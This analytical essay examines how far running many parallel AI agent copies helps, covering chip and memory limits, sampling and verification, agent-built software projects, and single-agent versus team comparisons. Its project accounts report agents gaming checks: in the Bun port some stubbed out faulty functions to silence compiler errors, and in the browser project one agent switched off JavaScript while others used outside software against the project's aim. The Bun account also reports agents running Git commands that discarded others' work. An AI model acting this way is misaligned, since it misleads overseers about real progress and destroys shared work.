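Adding chips makes a single copy faster only up to a point. When several chips run one copy together, they must exchange partial results at every layer, and the delays add up. In Erdil's simplified model, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s, and more chips would slow it down. For large systems, he considers these delays a tighter limit on speed than memory bandwidth.

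### Newer estimates for the whole world

Epoch's October 2026 analysis of demand for AI agents relies on a count based on memory supply. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300 chips could be equipped. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents each chip can run, counting each continuously running session as one agent.

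Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on frontier models. The count varies greatly with the model. A chart in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, shows 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. Switching from Fable 5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore multiplies the count by 30 to 60. If the world's computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate, new hardware would take about three years or more to produce the same increase.

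A session that never stops runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour work week. Li and Bye therefore equate the frontier agents with about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The comparison covers only hours. An agent may get through far more text in an hour than a person, or spend that hour on a task it can't do.

The estimates of 7 million and hundreds of millions cover different things, so the gap between them does not show one year's growth. The first covers the chips that one company used to run its models in 2025. The second covers three years of memory for the whole industry, including memory for chips that will train models, and some of that memory will reach working data centres late. The amount of memory in past shipments is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that its sales data combine the H100 with the H200, which has 76% more memory.

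Li and Bye also calculated that if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would come to between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. So prices would probably have to fall, or many of the possible agents would never run.

Context length matters as much in these global estimates as it does on one server. In its analysis of a compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated how fast the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could serve Kimi K2.6. It adjusted its theory to match 111 test runs, in which the hardware reached about 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and 30% of its peak memory bandwidth. The chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which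 are typical of heavy agent use. Epoch assumes users will accept no less than 35 tokens a second per session. At that speed, the chips could support at most about 570 million sessions at once with the shorter requests and 14 million with the longer ones.

### How many agents are running now?

Counts of agents in use are much rarer than estimates of how many could run. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents run at a time on its main internal research platform. That figure excludes the agents that Anthropic's customers run, which are probably far more numerous, and doesn't cover other developers.

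A single project may need very few copies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety study that Anthropic gave to nine agents in parallel. They worked for a total of 800 hours, or under four days each on average, and used about $18,000 of computing. At that rate, about $22 per agent-hour, 30,000 agents would cost around $16 million a day. Anthropic's other agents may well be cheaper, since research agents also run experiments, which use additional computing power.

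The closest measure of how many agents run outside the AI developers is the number of tokens they use. In August 2026, OpenRouter attributed 7.3 trillion tokens to agents and 1.4 trillion to people, according to Tom's Hardware. Six months earlier, the two totals had been level. OpenRouter infers whether an agent or a person is using a model from signs such as the rate of tool calls and the gaps between messages, and it puts unclear cases in a mixed category.

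These token totals make the number of agents look larger than it is. Each time an agent takes a step, the service counts its whole context again. An agent with a 50,000-token history that takes 100 short steps adds around 5 million tokens to the total, though it may have written only a few thousand. A person who asks one question adds a few hundred.

### Chips, memory supply and power

By January 2026, the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million, about 11% of the total. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI found that growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in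 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

The capacity to run agents has recently grown faster than computing power because newer chips have more and faster memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared the world's AI chips in the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Their capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The test workload is an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. One GB300 can handle eight times as much of this work as an H200, an older Nvidia chip.

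That pace may not last. A Russian news report on the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), cites Epoch's estimate that the next generation of Nvidia chips will improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. It also reports that, in a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the output the study's calculation predicts. An error of this size would halve the estimated number of agents, but it would affect the growth rate less if older chips fall short by a similar amount.

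A developer can grow faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it, but only for a while. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers hold most of the chips, they can expand only as fast as total production, unless the industry builds much faster than it does now. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Because these companies already take most of the supply, more memory for AI has to come from new production. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI. The memory manufacturer Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

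Power also limits the number of copies, and faster copies need more power each. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents came with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or about 1.1 kilowatts each, so the illustrative server draws about 9 kilowatts. If it runs 54 slow agents, each uses about 165 watts, roughly as much as a large television. A single fast agent would need all 9 kilowatts. One gigawatt could therefore run about 6 million slow agents or 110,000 fast ones.

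In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who heads the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts an "enormous" memory shortage but thinks the United States will supply enough power. By 2030, he expects the tightest limit to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, which would limit both processors and memory.

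Anyone who wants to run more copies also has to compete with other users for chips. In its analysis of a compute crunch, Epoch estimates worldwide demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, with demand growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. The demand figures are rough because they mix models of very different sizes and rely partly on how much a few technology companies let their engineers spend. If the trends hold, Epoch expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The same chips can run many more copies of a small model.

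## How much more gets done when copies are added?

Extra copies help most when each can try the same problem separately and a reliable check can pick out a correct answer. They add less when they must split one large job, because some steps have to wait for others and the copies interfere with each other's work.

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this probability over a set of problems is called coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

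For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 200 attempts give 98%. A better model needs far fewer copies. To reach a 95% chance of at least one success, the 2% model needs 149 attempts, while a model that succeeds 20% of the time needs 14.

These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that p is 0.04 for half the problems and 0 for the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 2% of the time on average, but coverage can never pass 50%.

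| Attempts | Coverage if p = 0.02 for every problem | Coverage if p = 0.04 for half and 0 for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | just under 50% |

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Making two attempts at each problem solves 50% of them, the same as making one. Putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula would wrongly give 75%.

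*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that a fairly weak model could solve many more problems when given repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults from real software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of fixing every fault on each attempt, ten attempts would have covered 82% of them. Coverage after 250 attempts was much lower because the model had little or no chance of fixing many of the faults. Brown and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of attempts often adds roughly the same number of percentage points to coverage. Here, eight doublings added 40 points, or about five each.

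In a later test on difficult mathematics problems, even the gain from each doubling of runs shrank. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran ChatGPT Agent 16 times on the first three tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark. Coverage rose from 27% with one run to 34% with two, 40% with four, 45% with eight and 49% with all 16. A simple extrapolation suggested that further runs might add six more points in total.

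Newer models have beaten those scores, but a stronger model can still replace many attempts by a weaker one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems in the hardest tier. GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version, got the same score in a single run.

### Picking the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt is right. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* (Naskręcki) analyses eleven independent attempts at one problem. The answer was an exact large integer, and reaching it required a chain of seven steps. Only one attempt got the right number, and a mathematician who didn't already know the answer would still have had to work out which attempt that was.

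Programmers can check answers by running tests, and a proof assistant can verify each step of a formal proof. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most fields have no such check, so the user has to select an answer some other way, often by majority vote, which picks the most common one. But voting can fail even when at least one attempt is almost certain to be right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%. Twenty attempts will include the right answer 99.9% of the time, but the wrong one will usually win the vote, and adding attempts makes that more likely.

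An automatic check can also accept wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a check by the probability τ that it accepts a correct answer and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. If an attempt has probability p of being correct, it is correct and accepted with probability τp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

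If the model that is right on 2% of attempts is paired with a check that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, only 29% of the accepted answers will be correct. More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't raise that share. If the check accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the share would be 95%.

Running the same check again may not help much, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other judges tend to accept it too.

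*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found this gap in practice. As the number of attempts grew, coverage kept rising while the accuracy of the selected answers levelled off. The researchers tried many remedies, including combining several checkers and having the model check itself, but none closed the gap consistently. Training a checker on the same kind of problem and using a stronger model to generate the answers produced the most repeatable gains.

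In a blinded audit, only a small fraction of the correct answers selected had a defensible derivation. That may not matter to a user who needs only the number, but a user who needs a proof would also have to check the reasoning.

### Three large engineering projects

Software comes with unusually good tests, and three companies' accounts from 2026 describe what happened when many agents worked on one large program.

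*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an Anthropic project in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser that agents built at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so all three accounts come from companies that sell coding agents.

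| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account published | February 2026 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | About 64 at peak |
| Length of run | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Undisclosed | About $165,000 |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | Over 1 million | About 1 million |

The peak for the browser comes from an interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Each large machine ran about 300 agents, which was possible because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model rather than running tools.

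The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. According to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. Bun passed all of its existing tests on every platform, and Anthropic now ships the Rust version inside Claude Code. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his own installation.

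These results are substantial, but they don't show how much each extra agent contributed, because none of the projects repeated the same job with half as many agents. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port, but nobody tested that.

Line counts are an unreliable measure of how much work gets done. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, gives the browser's size as 200,000 lines, a fifth of Cursor's figure. A later Cursor experiment also showed that a badly coordinated group can write several times as much code as a well-coordinated one for the same result.

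### Dividing the work

Carlini's compiler agents had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that records changes to the code, made the second choose another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent could work on getting a different open-source program to compile.

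Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide among agents because it is one giant task. Carlini reports that having 16 agents didn't help, because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

He got the work moving again with GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files to GCC to narrow the search. Because the agents tested different files, they found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

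Carlini also gave some agents standing roles. One merged duplicate code, another made the compiler faster, and others worked on the design or the documentation.

At Cursor, agents of equal status first coordinated through a shared file, with locks to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. The developer kiankyars (2026) found similar overhead in a smaller project, where 84 of 154 commits (saved changes) only claimed or released tasks.

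Cursor then replaced the locks with a check that rejected an agent's update if the shared file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to make small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

In the design that worked, planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers each completed one task without coordinating with the others. Planners could start more planners for particular areas. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that combined the workers' changes and checked their quality, but dropped it because it created more delays than it prevented.

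The Bun agents also interfered with each other at first. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a Git command that set aside uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another restored them, and another discarded all uncommitted changes. Sumner couldn't give every agent its own copy of the code because the disk would have filled up. He banned the risky commands and divided the agents among four working copies, with 16 agents on each.

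One agent then translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught code that would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, Sumner's workflow divided them by component among 64 agents.

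Cursor later measured the effect of coordination more directly. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes an experiment in which the company's old and new systems each built a copy of the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. Both systems used the same models and had the same time limit. Cursor scored their databases on a hidden set of millions of queries.

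With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents' changes to the same code clash. One file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents. Cursor paused the run. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the queries.

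With another combination of models, both systems eventually passed every query, but the old system needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. At the four-hour limit, the old system scored between 11% and 77% across all the combinations Cursor graded, and the new one scored between 73% and 85%.

In the new system, planners recorded design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts. Other agents split up files that had grown too large. Cursor also wrote its own replacement for Git. Cursor made all these changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. But the model and the task stayed the same, so coordination alone could determine whether a large group of agents made progress.

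Running more copies also cost less when a cheaper model carried out most of the tasks. When GPT-5.5 filled every role, the workers cost $9,373. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 carried out the tasks, the workers cost $411 and the whole run cost $1,339. Both runs eventually passed the full test suite.

### The human part, and the defects

People wrote little of the code in these projects, but they designed the conditions that let the agents write it. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built a system that tested changes more strictly before accepting them.

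Cursor's engineers could stop a browser run once it had started, but they could not steer it. They did their work between runs, revising the instructions and the coordination system.

Sumner took a more active part. He spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude before any coding began, then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output and had Claude change the workflow when something went wrong. For example, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within hours.

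The finished compiler could not produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so GCC compiled that stage instead. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, and his attempts often broke features that had worked.

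An agent switched off JavaScript in the browser because the part that runs it was unfinished. The agents also used outside software for page layout, although the aim was to build the browser from scratch. When Cursor first announced the project, its automatic tests were failing and the code had no build instructions. Willison tried the browser after Cursor added instructions, and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that he got a working window with legible pages, a garbled tab name and a large plus sign floating near Google's search button. Goldman described such systems as buggy, incomplete, expensive and not ready for production in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

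Cursor deliberately let its agents leave small mistakes for later commits to fix, because requiring every commit to work perfectly would have made the agents wait for one another. Lin told Willison that the error rate stayed stable, which suggests the agents were fixing errors about as fast as they made them.

Bun needed a higher standard because people already depended on it. The port introduced 19 known regressions (features that had worked before and then broke), and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that added a file to a list sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished releases, so the feature worked in the developers' test version but failed for users. The port also helped the team fix 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

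### Can research be divided the same way?

Copies added to a research project may make the same discoveries as each other, and a repeated discovery adds almost nothing. Factories don't have this problem, because building a second identical factory doubles the output of goods.

Forecasters often account for diminishing returns by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.4, near the low end of the values they use, a thousand times as many copies make progress about 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4). A year's work would then take around 23 days. Doubling the rate of progress would take about 5.7 times as many copies.

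The formula has diminishing returns but no ceiling. A billion times as many copies would give about 4,000 times the progress, and enough copies would do a century of research in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Trammell's example is a project to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could finish it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

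He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits useful research effort. If a laboratory's methods can keep at most 10,000 copies usefully busy, going from 100 copies to 10,000 would multiply progress by about 6.3 under the 0.4 formula. The next 90,000 copies would add nothing until the methods improved.

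Carlini's GCC test is a small example of such technology. It let all 16 agents work on the kernel at once, when previously they had got little more done than one agent could have. Cursor's move from locks to planners similarly raised the limit for its agents.

Trammell is mainly concerned with a feedback loop that many forecasts of rapid AI progress rely on. AI researchers improve the algorithms, which lets the same hardware support more or better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. He sets out three cases for what happens to this loop:

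- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research effort grows. The usual model's prediction still holds, including an explosion in progress if that model predicts one.
- It improves more slowly than the research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still explodes, though more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

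He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates alone can't establish this, let alone when it would happen.

Copies should be much easier to coordinate than people because new instances can start from the same context, as the fork in the date repair did, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell accepts this and expects a large one-time jump in how many AI researchers can work together. But he argues that the jump would raise the limit without removing it, so a fast-growing population of copies could eventually reach the new limit.

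Easy sharing also doesn't shorten experiments that have to happen in order. Some calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or other technical advances. A laboratory can't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once, because even if each weight in a 10-trillion-weight model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models.

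Copies are easy to brief because they are so similar, but this similarity may also make them worse at research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to train more varied AI teams, but he considers the lack of diversity among today's copies a severe limitation.

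Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would measure each group's progress over a fixed period and look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or slow each other down. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point can move.

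The fixed period would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of research as the easy improvements run out. But a small model trains quickly, so the results might overstate what added copies could achieve in research where each experiment takes weeks. Cursor's SQLite experiment covers part of the design, because it compared two ways of coordinating agents on one task. However, it didn't systematically vary the number of agents, and the task was to build a database from a manual rather than to do research.

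### Waiting for a person to check

Even agents that coordinate perfectly can finish work faster than people can review it. Suppose each agent proposes one change a day, and one developer needs half an hour to check each change. Sixteen agents would fill the developer's eight-hour day, and adding more would only lengthen the queue of unreviewed changes.

Large projects reach this limit quickly. Someone who read 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read the million lines of the Bun port once. Sumner instead read parts of the code beside the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and relied on tests that made more than a million checks. The tests already existed and were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation.

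Cognition points out that the browser and the compiler both had a simple, verifiable measure of success, which most real software lacks. In another Cursor project, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code to a different interface framework, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result was passing Cursor's early automatic checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

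Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. He writes that when the tests pass, the job is rarely done, though it is easy to assume so.

Many companies still have people closely supervise their agents. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% completed fewer than five. Agents have improved since then, but a company that kept supervising them this closely would roughly double the number of interventions if it doubled its agents.

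Other agents can take over some of the checking, usually for much less than the original work cost. Cursor tried giving reviewers the worker's full history, only its output, or only the code, and ran some of them on different models. No reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more because they missed different faults. Copies can share blind spots, so extra reviewers with the same weights as the worker could all miss the same faults.

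## Do agents that work together beat one agent given the same compute?

Several agents working together often do better than one run of the same model, but they also use more computation. A single agent can use extra computation too, by thinking for longer or making several attempts. Whether the team still does better depends largely on how much of this the researchers allow.

Choi and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a model debate test questions by answering them, reading one another's answers and then answering again. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) averaged their results over 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 percentage points. But a majority vote on the copies' first answers, before any copy had read another's, scored 74.7%, so the discussion used extra tokens and lowered the score.

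*PACE* sets out rules for comparisons like this. To show that teamwork helps, a researcher must compare the team with a baseline that used no teamwork and at least as many resources. To rule out a gain, the researcher only needs a baseline that did as well with fewer resources, as the vote did here. The researcher also has to name the resource, because two systems can use the same number of tokens and still differ in price, elapsed time or how often they run a tool.

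### Voting, debate and orchestration

Majority voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a choice from a list. Two reports on the same company won't match word for word, so the nearest equivalent is to have another instance read all the drafts and write a final version.

In a debate, every agent works on the whole problem. Each one answers the question, reads the other agents' answers and answers again, for a fixed number of rounds. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

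An orchestrated team divides the problem instead, as Cursor's planners did, and each agent usually sees only what it needs for its own part.

Debates cost more than the number of agents suggests, because the agents have to read as well as write. *PACE* expresses the cost of a debate as the number of independent samples, k, that would use the same number of tokens:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term, KT, counts one question and one answer for every agent in every round. The second term counts the latest answers of the K − 1 other agents, which each agent reads in every round after the first.

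With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the first term is 10 and the second is also 10, so the debate costs as much as 20 independent samples. The cost rises steeply as the debate grows:

| Agents | Rounds | Equivalent samples if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 35 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 |

If the agents reread the whole debate in each round instead of just the latest answers, the token count grows even faster. But the formula treats all tokens alike, and reading a token usually costs less than writing one, so the difference in price may be smaller than the difference in tokens.

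### What can agents learn from each other?

Suppose five copies of a model read a contract and discuss whether the tenant can end the lease early. They all have the same weights and the same contract, so their messages can't give any copy a clause it doesn't already have.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when agents receive the same prompt and no outside feedback, a perfect reader of the prompt would do as well without the agents' conversation as with it.

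Language models read imperfectly, though, so a copy may overlook what a clause implies until another copy points it out. This gain comes from extra computation, and the copy might also have noticed the implication by thinking for longer or trying again. The proof doesn't show which of these is the best use of tokens, so researchers have to test this.

The argument changes when agents have different information. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it, so the agents have to communicate. Agents can also get new information from outside, for example by running a program and seeing whether it works.

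Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a related argument about teams whose agents pass summaries to one another. An agent with the full material can write the same summary itself and continue from there, so in principle it can do at least as well as an agent that sees only the summary. But this assumes that the agent makes full use of its context. Models often miss relevant facts in long or cluttered contexts, and a team that filters the material well could then do better.

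Talking can also make agents less accurate, because they sometimes talk each other out of correct answers. In a simple model from *PACE*, each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. Average accuracy then rises only if it starts below a / (a + b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the threshold is about 67%. Agents that start with 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start with 90% fall to 83%. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 67%. The model is crude because it assumes an agent is equally likely to switch whether one peer disagrees or all of them do. But it offers one reason why debate might help weak agents and harm strong ones. A software test that rejects wrong changes would reduce b and so raise the threshold.

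### Tests with equal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Five copies debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1%, using about 14,000. The difference in scores is too small to show that voting is better, but the 95% interval rules out an advantage for debate of more than 3.5 percentage points.

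The agents seem to have learned little from each other's arguments. In a control condition, the researcher replaced every message from another agent with one about a different question, and the agents scored 0.550, almost as much as with relevant messages. Debate also made the group look more reliable than it was. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

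In an April 2026 study, Tran and Kiela instead gave the single agent and the team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They tested five kinds of team with four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

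The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 0.390 across the models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.380 for debate and 0.376 for a team that worked through the steps in order. With only 100 tokens, debate scored 0.370 and the single agent 0.290, but at that budget neither a single agent nor a team could produce a useful chain of reasoning.

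A single agent and a team with the same limit on thinking tokens may not do the same amount of thinking. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit when the model worked alone. A team produced more of it under the same total limit because it makes several calls. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.660 in a debate and 0.600 alone, both with a 500-token limit, and some of that lead may come from the extra reasoning. On the other set, a single Gemini agent's scores generally rose when the researchers asked it to analyse the question before answering.

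*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The team had a planner, an executor that took the actions, and a critic, all running the same model with 7 billion weights. The team and the single agent got the same number of model calls while their prompts were being improved automatically. The team succeeded on 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference well within chance. With the final prompts, the team used 32 calls per task and the single agent 18.

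The automatic search left the planner and critic with empty prompts, although both roles still had default instructions. The critic commented 163 times during the test and never changed the executor's decision. Dylan and colleagues suggest that such a small model can't play three usefully different roles. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about teams of stronger models.

### An audit of nine studies

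*PACE* (November 2026) also audits nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single run and a set of independent samples. The team beat the single run in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those it had no lead over the independent samples. Most of those 53 leads over the single run were small enough to have arisen by chance.

The audit found 474 comparisons between teams and baselines that used several samples or matched the team's use of some resource. On average, the teams scored 4.2 points lower than these baselines, and they did not beat them in 74% of the comparisons. In the comparisons that matched a resource, the teams scored only 1.2 points lower on average.

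These averages don't show how often teamwork helps in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the nine studies deliberately, and six were themselves sceptical audits. The nine also include Tran and Kiela's study, so the audit is not independent evidence.

In one study in the audit, Wunderlich and colleagues found that teams beat single agents by an average of 2 points at roughly comparable compute. Ke and colleagues reported a gain of 8.9 points when they introduced their method, but a later audit of the method found a loss of 2.4 points. The two evaluations used different baselines.

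### When the task can be divided

Most of the tests so far gave every agent the same question. Orchestrated teams have more to gain on tasks with separate parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published the most systematic comparison of such tasks in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five ways to organise the work:

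- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the problem with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to each other directly.

The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for each benchmark, averaged over the models. The percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's score.

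| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
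| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The gain on financial analysis is also large in absolute terms, from 0.349 to 0.631. To assess a merger, one agent could study the regulations and the news, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and tended to search too narrowly.

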